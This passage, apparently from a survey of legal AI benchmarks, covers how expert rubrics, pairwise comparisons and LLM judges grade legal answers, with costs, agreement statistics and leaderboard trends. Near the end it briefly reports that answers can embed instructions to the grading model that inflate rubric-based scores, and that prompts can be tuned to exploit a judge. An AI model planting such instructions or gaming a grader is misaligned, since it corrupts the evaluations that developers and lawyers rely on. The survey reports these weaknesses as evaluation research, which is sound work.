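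To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons, keeping each excellent answer but replacing the weaker one with a new, longer version. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before this change and 43.7% of the time after it.

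A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q:

- before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, so Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the excellent answers. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

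The .908 correlation is therefore weak evidence that comparisons detect legal quality apart from length. The lawyers were not necessarily biased, since the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

The intended order may also differ from what experienced lawyers value. Lawyers with at most three years' experience chose the higher-level answer in about 75% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in about 56%. Senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, but the two groups had only three and seven members, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

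The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. Harvey's lawyers wrote them to check whether an answer contained what the task required, not to separate three answers by the same model. One task was to identify the form to file for a contested proxy statement, and its rubric had only two criteria. When Yang and colleagues used the same criterion to compare answers from different levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If all three answers mention the correct form, a criterion that checks for it cannot distinguish them, however many lawyers apply it.

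Rubrics may work better on answers from different models than on those in JudgmentBench, where one model wrote every answer and all six qualities rose or fell together. Nagl points out that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect this. A real memo might analyse the law deeply but misquote the contract, and two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is better than a shallow but accurate one.

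JudgmentBench is good evidence that lawyers compare answers faster than they score them, and that Harvey's rubrics ranked the answers in the study poorly. It is much weaker evidence that comparison is generally the better way to judge legal work.

### Why benchmark builders still use rubrics

A rubric records why an answer received its score, while a pairwise judgment records only which of two answers was better. If a memo on the trailer question loses points for not advising the haulier to file a claim in the bankruptcy, the developer knows what the model missed, and another lawyer can check whether the grader was right.

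German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which Nagl considers a major argument against grading exams by preference alone. He thinks pairwise comparison is better suited to leaderboards, where the aim is to rank models. Nagl works on rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may affect his views.

Rubric scores are also easier to correct than pairwise judgments. If a criterion turns out to misstate the law, the benchmark's builders can delete it and recalculate every score from the existing marks. Nobody could tell which pairwise preferences had been affected by the same misunderstanding, so the lawyers would have to compare the answers again.

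Finally, a preference does not show whether either answer is good enough to use. If two models both wrongly tell the haulier to stop paying, a lawyer can still prefer the better-written memo, which raises that model's ranking. A lawyer grading with a rubric could fail both. This matters when tracking progress, because some model always ranks first, whether or not its advice is correct.

Rubrics and comparisons can be combined. Yang and colleagues suggest giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons, or deriving a rubric from comparisons they have already made. Lawyers could also check the legal requirements with a rubric, which is slower, and then use the faster comparison method to find remaining differences in quality between answers that tie.

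### What it costs to grade many models

The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent about 242 hours on their judgments. Yang and colleagues value this time at \$48,500, at \$1,000 an hour for lawyers from two large firms and \$125 an hour for the others. The actual cost was lower because the firms' lawyers worked without charge. These figures imply that the firms' lawyers contributed only about 21 hours but over 40% of the estimated value.

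This paid for judgments of answers from a single model. The expert-hours formula from the first section gives an idea of what a larger benchmark would need. Imagine one with 400 tasks, 90 models and three graders per answer, where each grading takes 4.73 minutes:

| Work | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | 400 × 3 hours | 1,200 |
| Grading the answers | 400 × 90 × 3 × 4.73 minutes | About 8,500 |

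The estimate of writing time uses PLawBench's average of three hours per task. Grading would take about seven times as long and, at \$125 an hour, cost more than \$1 million. Each new model would add about 95 hours, and total grading time would exceed writing time after 13 models.

Grading would take about 2,800 hours with one lawyer per answer and nearly 20,000 with seven. A builder could also have several lawyers grade a sample of answers to measure agreement, and have one lawyer grade the rest.

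Comparing answers in pairs does not always take less time than scoring each one with a rubric. In JudgmentBench, three answers form three pairs, so both methods require the same number of judgments. But 90 answers form 4,005 pairs. One lawyer would need about 128 hours per task to compare them all, but only about seven to score all 90 answers with a rubric. With that many answers, comparison saves time only if lawyers judge a small sample of the pairs. In the time it takes to score every answer once, a lawyer could compare each answer with about five others.

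The 4.73-minute median is probably too low for planning because the total time depends on the mean, which is higher when a few answers take very long. Yang and colleagues also encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment.

Longer and more complex work takes longer to grade. In JudgmentBench, the median time for all three judgments on a task ranged from 5.4 minutes for the question about the proxy form to 21.6 minutes for the task of drafting replies to the arguments in a summary judgment brief.

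Harvey's LAB would probably take much longer to grade. Its rubrics have about 57 criteria per task, compared with an average of 13 in JudgmentBench. At the same pace per criterion, a lawyer would need about 21 minutes to grade one answer, not counting any extra time to read longer documents. If three lawyers each graded one model's answers to all 1,749 tasks, they would spend about 1,800 hours in total, which explains much of the appeal of using an LLM judge instead.

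## Can legal tasks and rubrics be produced automatically?

An LLM judge saves grading time, but it still needs a rubric or reference answer, and lawyers can spend hours writing one. Benchmark builders have tried to save that time by reusing exams, taking answers from court decisions, generating cases and having language models draft rubrics.

All of these methods reduce the amount of writing, but none has a check as good as the one for coding tasks mined from GitHub, where a program can confirm that a test fails on the old code and passes after the fix.

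### Reusing official exams

Universities and bar examiners have already paid experts to write legal questions and answers. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023 and put on its website. The benchmark has 2,841 open questions, each with a professor's reference answer.

The exams also contained 761 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which Fan and colleagues turned into 4,696. If a question has five statements about a contract, there are 32 possible combinations of true and false, so a program can list the correct combination with up to 31 wrong ones. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with four choices to 36% with 32. Adding choices makes guessing harder without any extra legal work, but the new questions add little legal content because they reuse the old statements.

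Brazil's bar examiners publish a model answer and a table of points. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) used these tables for OAB-Bench, which has 105 questions from three editions of the exam. One question concerns a convicted person who has died. A candidate earns 0.20 points for the principle that punishment cannot pass to someone else, 0.35 for concluding that the death ends the punishment, and 0.10 for citing a legal basis. The candidate can use any of four names for the principle and cite any of three legal sources.

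Even this key omitted some rules. To find out how examiners apply it, Pires and colleagues watched online videos by teachers and successful candidates. They then told their LLM judge, for example, that candidates should not lose the points for a sound argument if they cite the wrong article.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) does the same with eight exams for aspiring Brazilian judges. It has 58 analytical questions and 16 exercises in drafting a judgment, all with official rubrics.

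These benchmarks required almost no new legal writing, but they are vulnerable to contamination. OAB-Bench uses exams held in 2024, after the known training cutoffs of the models it first tested. That protection disappears as newer models come out, so the builders have to keep adding exams. Brazil holds its bar exam three times a year, and each edition supplies 35 questions. This regular supply makes the exam the closest legal equivalent to the programming contests that LiveCodeBench draws on.

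Exams also differ from practice because they usually supply all the facts. One Magis-Bench exercise describes a company's tax debt, lists the government's arguments and forbids candidates to add facts. Practising lawyers often have to discover the facts and may not know which ones matter. Magis-Bench also warns that official rubrics may reflect examiners' preferences more than good practice.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, doesn't use task-specific rubrics. Its LLM judge applies a 2014 Thai Bar Council regulation that works for any question with a reference conclusion. A well-reasoned answer earns seven or eight points out of ten if it reaches the reference conclusion, but at most four if it reaches a different one, even if both conclusions are defensible.

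### Using court decisions and existing annotations

Fan and colleagues describe earlier Swiss benchmarks that ask models to predict a case's outcome, area of law or importance. Their builders often extracted the correct labels with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For instance, a program could label every judgment containing "the appeal is dismissed" as a loss for the person who appealed.

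Search patterns can label thousands of cases without a lawyer, but they limit the benchmark to questions whose answers a pattern can find. Fan and colleagues note that these tasks may be less natural than hand-labeled ones. Outcome labels also have the problem described earlier, that a court's decision depends on much more than the quality of the arguments.

Existing annotations can also supply background material. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) collected the precedents that expert commentaries on the Korean bar exam cite as necessary for a good answer, then tested models with and without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice score rose from 66.1% to 89.3% with the precedents, which suggests that most of its mistakes came from gaps in legal knowledge. Separating these mistakes from others took little extra work because the commentators had already chosen the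 precedents.

Old annotations can contain mistakes, and automatic filters may not catch them. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) reuses answers from a Chinese set of legal consultations and has a language model filter them. The filter gives full marks for citation to any answer that names a specific provision, and its instructions forbid it to judge whether the provision is the right one. An answer that cites the wrong law could therefore remain in the benchmark.

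### Hiding facts: SG-LegalClarify

Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark of 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law, in November 2026. According to Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, qualified legal professionals rather than a model wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which leave out facts needed for the answer. The other 760 scenarios are complete versions of those questions.

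For example, someone might ask what penalty they face for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. The model can ask a simulated user for these facts before it answers. Comparing its results with those from a version that supplies the facts shows how much worse it does when it has to gather them itself.

Experts also wrote the 12,546 grading criteria, nearly seven per scenario. The criteria cover identifying the issues, recalling the rules, applying them and reaching the right conclusion. A panel of three LLMs grades the responses, and the builders chose the panel by comparing models' assessments with human experts'.

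The 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 63.0% with it. Without search, they asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time.

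Scale AI announced the project in July, four months before the release, although the writing may have started earlier. The pairing saved time because one set of facts produced two scenarios. Lawyers still had to write the criteria and choose which facts to hide, as they did for PLawBench's consultation tasks.

*LexPilot* (2026) also tests clarifying questions, in Chinese civil cases, but uses a simpler standard. A judge checks whether a model's question is relevant and whether it can be answered from the annotated case facts. A model succeeds if it asks one good question in two rounds, so the score does not show whether it would have found everything it needed.

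### Generating cases from statutes and contracts

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come much closer to full automation. Their pipeline turned Canadian federal legislation into 1,915 questions with answers:

1. A program splits long statutes into parts that fit into a model's input.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite writes a scenario and a question, with supporting quotations.
3. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from another company, answers the question.
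4. Code checks that both models' quotations appear in the statute.
5. GLM-5.2, a third company's model, grades a sample of the answers. The pipeline discards those with a low mark and keeps all the answers outside the sample.

Step 4 is reliable but narrow. Models often join separate pieces of a provision, so the code accepts a quotation if every piece appears somewhere in the statute. A quotation could omit "unless the buyer is a diplomat" and still pass. Only step 5 tests the reasoning, and it covers only some of the answers.

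The questions may also be easier than real disputes. In one, a foreign embassy in Ottawa buys a home for visiting diplomats, and the model has to defend the purchase against a ban on foreign buyers. The statute expressly exempts such purchases. A generator given only the statute will tend to produce cases that its text resolves, unlike many of the cases lawyers argue about.

Xu and colleagues use most of the examples to train a small model and hold back 195 for testing. They score the model's answers by similarity to Nemotron's, so imitating Nemotron's mistakes would raise the score. They acknowledge that this method does not measure legal correctness.

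*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses a method closer to SWE-smith's, which breaks working code. Language models insert faults into existing contracts, so the benchmark's builders know what a reviewer should find. Some faults make the contract contradict itself, as when one clause allows 30 days for payment and another allows 60. Others conflict with a statute or precedent, which could make the clause unenforceable.

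A contract has no tests to confirm that a change broke something, so *Better Call CLAUSE* uses language models both to insert faults and to validate them. The original contract may also contain contradictions, and if a model finds one, an answer key that lists only the inserted faults would count it as a false alarm.

### Having a model draft the rubric

KCL-Essay, the open-text part of Oh and colleagues' benchmark, has 169 questions from the Korean bar exams of 2021 to 2025. A licensed attorney helped draft rubrics for one question each in civil, criminal and public law. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used these rubrics as examples to write criteria for every question, based on an expert's solution.

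Three attorneys reviewed 744 of the 2,739 criteria (27%) and corrected 13, or about 2%. Oh and colleagues considered this error rate low enough to generate the whole set automatically, without attorneys reviewing the rest. If the same rate applies to the other 1,995, about 35 of them are faulty.

By comparison, having experts write and check reference answers and rubrics for *LexRubric* cost about \$154,000, or roughly \$237 for each of its 649 final tasks. KCL-Essay avoided most of that expense only because Korean experts had already written the solutions.

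Gemini 2.5 Flash also grades the answers and is one of the models tested. On the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, it scored 5.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.1 when neither model had the precedents, but on the essays it scored 8.2 points higher. It may be better at essays, but a rubric and a judge that share its tendencies could also raise its essay score.

Results for generated rubrics elsewhere are less encouraging. Nagl cites three studies in which generated rubrics fell short of expert ones, and another in which agreement went down when models expanded on human-written rubrics.

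### What a reference answer leaves out

As Nagl explains, a reference answer does not show how many points each step deserves, which alternatives are equally good, or which mistakes are most serious.

**Weights.** KCL-Essay gives each question the points it had in the bar exam but divides them equally among the question's criteria. Under this rule, each of the three parts of the Brazilian question about the dead convict would be worth about 0.22 points. The citation would then be worth more than twice its official value, and the conclusion much less than its official value. Fan and colleagues had a similar problem even without a rubric. Two legally trained team members had to revise the judge's instructions repeatedly, and one of the main difficulties was deciding how heavily to penalise errors.

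Oh and colleagues told Gemini to include a criterion for reaching the same conclusion as the model answer. That works if only one conclusion is defensible. If two are defensible, someone has to notice the second and write criteria for the different steps that lead to it.

A rubric extracted from a solution is unlikely to penalize fatal errors, because the solution contains none. For example, a memo on the trailer question might explain finance leases perfectly but add that the haulier can safely withhold payment during a dispute. The memo could earn most of the points even though following its advice would put the client in default.

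Nagl describes a real case of this, from the exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. A language model wrote three judgments, and an LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

Drafting with a model can still save time if a lawyer makes these decisions. Nagl suggests that a draft should label the source of each criterion, so the examiner can see which criteria restate the solution and which propose a weight, add an alternative or rest on an assumption. The lawyer can then concentrate on the parts that need judgment.

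### What plays the part of the failing test?

Half of the coding check is confirming that a known good solution passes, and law has a reasonable substitute for that half. Oh and colleagues graded the expert solutions against the generated rubrics, and the solutions scored 99.2%. For Magis-Bench, GPT-5.2 was given the official rubrics and wrote answers that averaged 9.96 out of 10. These tests can reveal a criterion that no answer could meet, but they cannot show that a rubric accepts a different kind of good answer, because the answers and the rubrics came from the same source.

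The other half, confirming that a bad solution fails, is harder. A bug gives programmers a known failure to start from, but a legal question has no earlier version that was wrong. The methods above replace it in different ways:

| Method | Closest equivalent to a failing test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions as labels | The court's ruling | A good argument that lost |
| Hidden facts, as in SG-LegalClarify | The facts that a lawyer removed | Relevant facts that the lawyer overlooked |
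| Inserted faults, as in *Better Call CLAUSE* | The clause that a model changed | Changes that do no legal harm |
| Generated cases, as in *GRACE* | A search for each quotation | Bad reasoning from real quotations |
| Rubrics, as in *LexRubric* | Answers from weaker models | Mistakes that strong and weak models share |

*LexRubric* tested each question on three Qwen3 models of very different sizes and flagged a rubric if a smaller model beat a larger one or if the scores barely differed. An AI tool then looked for defects, and legal experts confirmed every revision. *LexRubric* dropped questions that still could not separate the models. Comparing model scores catches vague criteria without a lawyer having to reread every rubric, but it assumes the larger model gives the better legal answer, which will not always be true.

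Formal logic, which SARA's builders used for tax law, could in principle provide a stricter test, because a solver can check whether a conclusion follows. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tried this and found that solvers often could not reach a conclusion because the text left some conditions unstated. Language models wrongly filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The human annotators also disagreed, mostly about whether the text supported a conclusion or left it open. A solver can check the logic once the assumptions are fixed, but the legal question is often which assumptions the law permits.

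## How reliably can a language model grade legal answers?

When experts have written a rubric for the task, a good language model's grades can match lawyers' grades about as closely as lawyers' grades match each other. Without a task-specific standard, some models' grades have been almost unrelated to the experts'. Even with a good standard, models can miss mistakes that lawyers consider fatal.

### What the judge receives

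LLM judges differ mainly in the standard that their prompt supplies.

The simplest prompt lists the same generic criteria, such as accuracy, reasoning and clarity, for every task. A model grading a memo on the trailer question with this prompt has to work out for itself whether the haulier can stop paying.

A second kind of prompt adds a reference answer, such as the attorney's own advice to the haulier. The grading model then has the correct conclusion, but it still has to assess how much each difference from the reference matters.

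A third kind supplies a rubric for the task. One criterion might be "States that the promise to pay became irrevocable when the haulier accepted the trailers". The judge only has to check whether the memo includes this point, because a lawyer has already decided that it matters and how much credit it earns.

### Checking one criterion

*LexRubric* gives a complete example of the third method. Three creditors have claims on the same car. B has a registered mortgage, C received the car later as a pledge, and D repaired it and is keeping it until someone pays the bill. The question is in what order they get paid when the car is sold, and the model answers D, then B, then C.

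One criterion, worth eight points, requires the answer to state that D's right, called a lien, is a statutory right and takes priority over earlier rights that the parties created by agreement. The check works like this:

1. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, receives the question, the answer and this one criterion.
2. The prompt tells it to be strict. If the answer misses part of the criterion, is too general, or meets it only after several steps of inference, the criterion is not met.
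3. The judge writes a short explanation and returns "true" or "false".
4. If the result is "true", the answer earns the eight points.

The answer earned the points, although the English version never calls the lien statutory. A stricter grader might have withheld them, so graders can disagree even on a yes-or-no check.

The answer also earned eight points for placing B ahead of C and ten for stating the full order. It earned none for citing the Civil Code because it cited no articles. Another criterion would have deducted points for reversing the order. For criteria like that, the prompt includes a note that "true" means the answer contains the mistake, since a judge could otherwise return "true" for a good answer.

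The total was 26 points. The judge does not calculate it, which is sensible because, as Nagl notes, language models make mistakes in addition.

### How much the standard matters

The weakest results in Nagl's survey come from language models given only generic grading criteria. Wendlinger and colleagues had open models grade students' solutions to a German criminal-law case without a sample solution or rubric. The models' grades had a near-zero or negative correlation with research assistants' grades. In another study, a model's ratings of general correctness had a correlation of only .02 to .08 with legal experts' ratings.

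One reason is that a model grading without a reference answer tends to match experts' grades only on questions it could answer correctly itself. If it would wrongly answer that the haulier can stop paying, it will mark down the memos that give the right advice.

Generic criteria did much better in a study of German court press releases, where the grading model's ranking of ten AI systems correlated at .94 with the experts' ranking. Ranking whole systems is easier than grading single answers, because errors on individual press releases partly cancel out in each system's average.

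The clearest evidence comes from studies that gave the same model different amounts of guidance. Al Zubaer and colleagues had GPT-5 grade German exam scripts and used a weighted kappa to measure agreement, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Giving the model both a sample solution and a points scheme, rather than neither, raised agreement from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The points scheme helped more than the sample solution.

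The same additions reduced GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study had only 87 scripts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But Cope and colleagues found a similar pattern in 205 scripts from four US law-school finals. GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades was .66 to .80 with a bare prompt and .78 to .93 with the professor's rubric.

### Judges with a reference answer

LEXam's judge grades against the professor's reference answer. Compared with the three experts who agreed with one another at only .49, it passed the *alternative annotator test*, which works roughly as follows:

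1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or that expert came closer to the remaining experts' marks.
3. Repeat this for every expert, giving the judge a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person.
4. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the experts.

Passing the test suggests that the judge could replace one of the experts without making the marks much less consistent. That is a modest standard when agreement among the experts is .49, and the test cannot show that any particular mark is right.

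*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on German case solutions. For each of 15 tasks, it used one solution by an unaided person, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received an expert's reference solution and ten general criteria based on German grading practice.

On human-written solutions, the judge's marks had a correlation of .76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of .60. The judge's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers' because its errors cancelled out, but its individual marks were off by about 2.7 points on the 18-point German scale. An error of that size could turn a clear pass into a fail.

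The judge, like the other five in the study, did worse on solutions written by models. The correlation fell to .64, and the judge could replace none of the five reviewers, compared with three for solutions written by people. This is a concern for benchmarks, which mostly use judges to grade models.

These results are preliminary because only 15 of the solutions came from models and some reviewers graded as few as seven. For the human-written solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers the judge could replace runs from 15% to 95%.

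The model judge disagreed with the reviewers most often about presentation and about conclusions reached through different reasoning from the reference solution's. The second kind of disagreement is more serious because a sound argument could lose marks for differing from the expert's.

### Judges with a rubric

For PLawBench, the benchmark of Chinese legal practice, Shi and colleagues tested three candidate judges on at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. Three experts graded every response in the sample. The correlations between the judges' marks and the experts' were:

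| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | .81 | .72 | .86 |
| Qwen3-Max | .61 | .75 | .85 |
| GPT-5.1 | .81 | .71 | .47 |

GPT-5.1 was as good as Gemini at grading case analysis but far worse at grading consultations, in which a model must ask a client for missing facts. Benchmark builders therefore need to test a grading model on each type of task it will grade.

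Shi and colleagues chose Gemini. Because they picked it for its results on this sample, its correlations on new answers may be slightly lower.

*LexRubric* compares the language-model judge with three legal experts, each of whom checked six models' answers to 50 questions against individual criteria. On average, the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79% of criteria, a kappa of .59. Rankings of the six models based on the experts' marks and the judge's marks agreed on the order of 90% of model pairs, so on average they differed on one or two of the 15 pairs.

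Three other LLM judges agreed with the main judge on about 99% of pairs. That comparison included all 18 models in the benchmark, some so weak that any judge would rank them last. Judges may also make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them can't replace checking their grades against lawyers' grades.

Some of the disagreements could also be the experts' mistakes, since low pay may have encouraged them to check quickly. They received about \$1.50 per question, which covered all six answers. With an average of 19 criteria, that comes to about 114 checks per question.

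### Are judges more consistent than attorneys?

For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues compared three candidate judges with the majority verdict of three attorneys on 341 criteria from 45 answers to 15 questions.

| Grader | Compared with | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Majority of attorneys | 87.4% | .73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Majority of attorneys | 87.4% | .72 |
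| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Majority of attorneys | 86.5% | .71 |
| An attorney | Another attorney | 83.4% | .64 |

The model judges seem more reliable than the attorneys, but the comparison is uneven. The majority view of three attorneys is less erratic than one attorney's view, so it is easier to agree with.

The size of this advantage follows from the figures. On a pass-or-fail criterion, three attorneys either all agree or split two to one. If they all agree, all three possible pairs match. If they split, only one pair in three matches. If U is the share of criteria on which all three agree, then:

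**0.834 = U + (1 − U) / 3**

This gives U = 0.751, so the attorneys were unanimous on about 75% of the criteria and split two to one on the other 25%. The average attorney therefore matched the majority on about 92% of criteria (0.751 + 0.249 × 2/3), a higher rate than any of the judges achieved. But this comparison favours the attorneys, because each one's own vote helps to form the majority.

Comparing the judge with individual attorneys would be fairer. The published figures don't include that comparison for GPT-5.4, but they do limit the possible results. The judge would match the average attorney 87% of the time if all its disagreements with the majority were on criteria that split the attorneys, and 79% of the time if they were all on criteria where the attorneys were unanimous. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time, which is between those two figures, so the judge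 could be slightly more or slightly less consistent with attorneys than they are with each other.

The meaning of the 83.4% is also unclear. In the results table, Drozdov and colleagues describe it as agreement between pairs of attorneys, which is how Nagl reads it, but elsewhere they describe it as agreement with the majority. If the second description is right, the judges did match the majority better than the average attorney.

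Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because its errors were more balanced. It wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, while Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. Under all-pass scoring, a judge that is too strict can lower scores considerably. The team also checked for bias and found no sign that judges favoured models from their own company.

GPT-5.4 reached the same pass-or-fail result as the attorneys' majority on 39 of the 45 whole answers (86.7%). With so few answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 94%.

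### Errors that a good average can hide

The most striking failure occurred on the Polish exam described in the previous section. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on it. Poland's Public Procurement Office initiated the study to find out whether AI could help the appeals board's members.

All three failed the written part, which gives candidates two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The LLM judge gave the answers 85 to 90 points, while the examiners gave them 8 to 37, a gap of at least 48 points.

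The judge had the examiners' own standard, so a missing standard cannot explain the result. Nagl suggests listing the fatal errors in advance, each with a deduction or a maximum grade, but nobody has tested whether this would have corrected the Polish scores.

Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the models were from 2025, so newer judges may do better. Still, the study shows why builders should include badly flawed answers when they validate a judge. The OAB-Bench judge, by contrast, was checked against the official marks of three candidates who had all passed.

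A panel of LLM judges could also look unanimous on a question that divides lawyers. Nagl reports that where the rules left a point open in the Thai bar exam study, 22 of 26 LLM judges gave marks that matched or came close to the examiners' majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading.

Another weakness is that an answer can include instructions to the model grading it. Nagl reports that such instructions often raise rubric-based graders' marks. The risk is greatest when someone has an interest in the score, as a company does on a public leaderboard.

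Developers can also exploit a judge without any such instructions. Nagl and other researchers adjusted prompts to earn higher marks from a strict judge on LEXam, but the prompts fit that judge's preferences too closely. Prompts adjusted for a lenient judge worked better with other judges than these did.

A judge's standards can also change. Nagl cites evidence that updating the underlying model can shift its marks by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Builders should keep the same version of the judge, or regrade all the old answers when they change it. But keeping the same judge can also cause problems. GPT-5.4 still grades every model on Legal Research Bench, and may be less able to follow the arguments of much newer ones such as Gemini 4 Carbon.

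Many benchmarks have not checked their judges enough to reveal these problems. According to Nagl, Magis-Bench compared its judge only with other LLM judges, and Harvey published no figures on how well the judge for its Legal Agent Benchmark agrees with lawyers.

### LegalBench2: testing judges on attorneys' preferences

The studies above mostly test whether a model can apply a written standard. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's rankings agreed only weakly with attorneys' overall rankings, though agreement was higher when the model compared answers than when it used a rubric.

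Guha's *LegalBench2* describes a benchmark for what lawyers call judgement, on which experts may reasonably disagree. It includes tasks from transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid and arbitration. Several attorneys compare pairs of responses to each task, and their preferences determine the ranking.

The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives an example in which a litigator needs a short, plain-English summary of a court's ruling on personal jurisdiction, the court's power over a defendant. The LLM judge is given two summaries that state the ruling accurately and has to predict which one an experienced litigator would prefer. One puts the ruling after two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out the limits the court placed on its reasoning. The other opens with the ruling, identifies the two decisive facts and explains how far the decision reaches.

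This example has a fairly obvious winner. On closer pairs, even a perfect judge could not agree with every attorney. If 60% of attorneys prefer response A, a judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen attorney 60% of the time, which is the best possible score on that pair. Two randomly chosen attorneys will match each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would help lawyers find the models that best suit their preferences. But each attorney would have to make enough comparisons to identify those preferences. The announcement treats building and validating faithful language-model judges as an open research problem, and gives no results for any judge.

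The project also relies on lawyers to contribute tasks, legal documents and, ideally, pairs of responses written by people. Once validated, a language model judge could replace many human comparisons, but building the test for that judge requires the same scarce expertise as building other legal benchmarks.

### What a judge saves

Nagl concludes that an expert rubric with a language-model judge checked against lawyers is currently the best-supported way to compare models on legal work. Legal Research Bench indicates roughly how much attorney time this saves.

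Fifteen attorneys wrote and reviewed its questions, at about four attorney-hours each. The leaderboard covers 91 models on 208 test questions, according to Drozdov and colleagues, and each question has about nine criteria. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took about 22 seconds per criterion. At that pace, the main tasks would take:

| Work | Attorney hours |
|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing all 413 questions | About 1,650 |
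| Three attorneys grading every model on the leaderboard | About 3,200 |
| Three attorneys checking the 341 criteria used to validate the judge | About 6 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because research answers are long and attorneys may need to look up the sources. But the same correction would apply to both, so the judge would still replace more than 99% of the grading time. It would save about 35 attorney-hours on each new model, leaving only the cost of running the judge, unless the attorneys decide to validate it again.

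Writing and reviewing the questions still takes 1,650 hours. Validating the judge takes far less time, so builders could do much more of it. Checking ten times as many answers would take the three attorneys about 60 hours in total, roughly the time needed to write 15 questions. It would reduce the margin of error on the judge's whole-answer agreement from about ten percentage points to about three, and the larger sample could include answers from newer models and answers with fatal mistakes.

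## How well do legal benchmarks track the progress of language models?

Because LLM judges are cheap, testers can add new models to legal leaderboards within weeks of release. The leaderboards clearly show that models have improved, but they are much worse at showing which leading model is best. Different scoring rules also give very different impressions of how much models have improved.

### LegalBench since 2023

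Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks 151 models on LegalBench, whose tasks mostly have short answers. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Older models on the same list show when scores levelled off:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Early 2023 | 64.37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Late 2023 | 80.46% |
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | 82.21% |
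| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84.32% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86.02% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.03% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 87.40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | By June 2026 | 88.56% |

LegalBench scores rose 16 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, but only about three points a year after that. The steep rise ended in late 2023, only months after the benchmark came out. Activant Capital, an investment firm, listed Claude Fable 5 at 88.6% on 17 June 2026, and no model had beaten that score by mid-October.

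Models may also be unable to gain all of the remaining 11 points. One LegalBench question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Vals AI expects Rule 4, which covers notice of a new lawsuit, and marked an answer based mainly on Rule 5 as wrong. But Rule 5 covers notice of later documents, and the question does not specify which kind of notice. If many questions are like this, the highest achievable score is well below 100%. Without an estimate of that score, it is hard to tell whether LegalBench is saturated or, in the terms of Akhtar and colleagues, only stagnated.

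Scores from different versions of the leaderboard are not comparable. Vals AI's *LegalBench Benchmark*, in a version from April 2025, gives GPT-4 Turbo 78.0%, about 2.5 points less than the current list, and Gemini 1.0 Pro 73.4%, about three points more. A typical year of progress is also about three points. Both models were already old in 2025, so the differences probably come from changes in how Vals AI ran or scored the test.

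### Legal Research Bench

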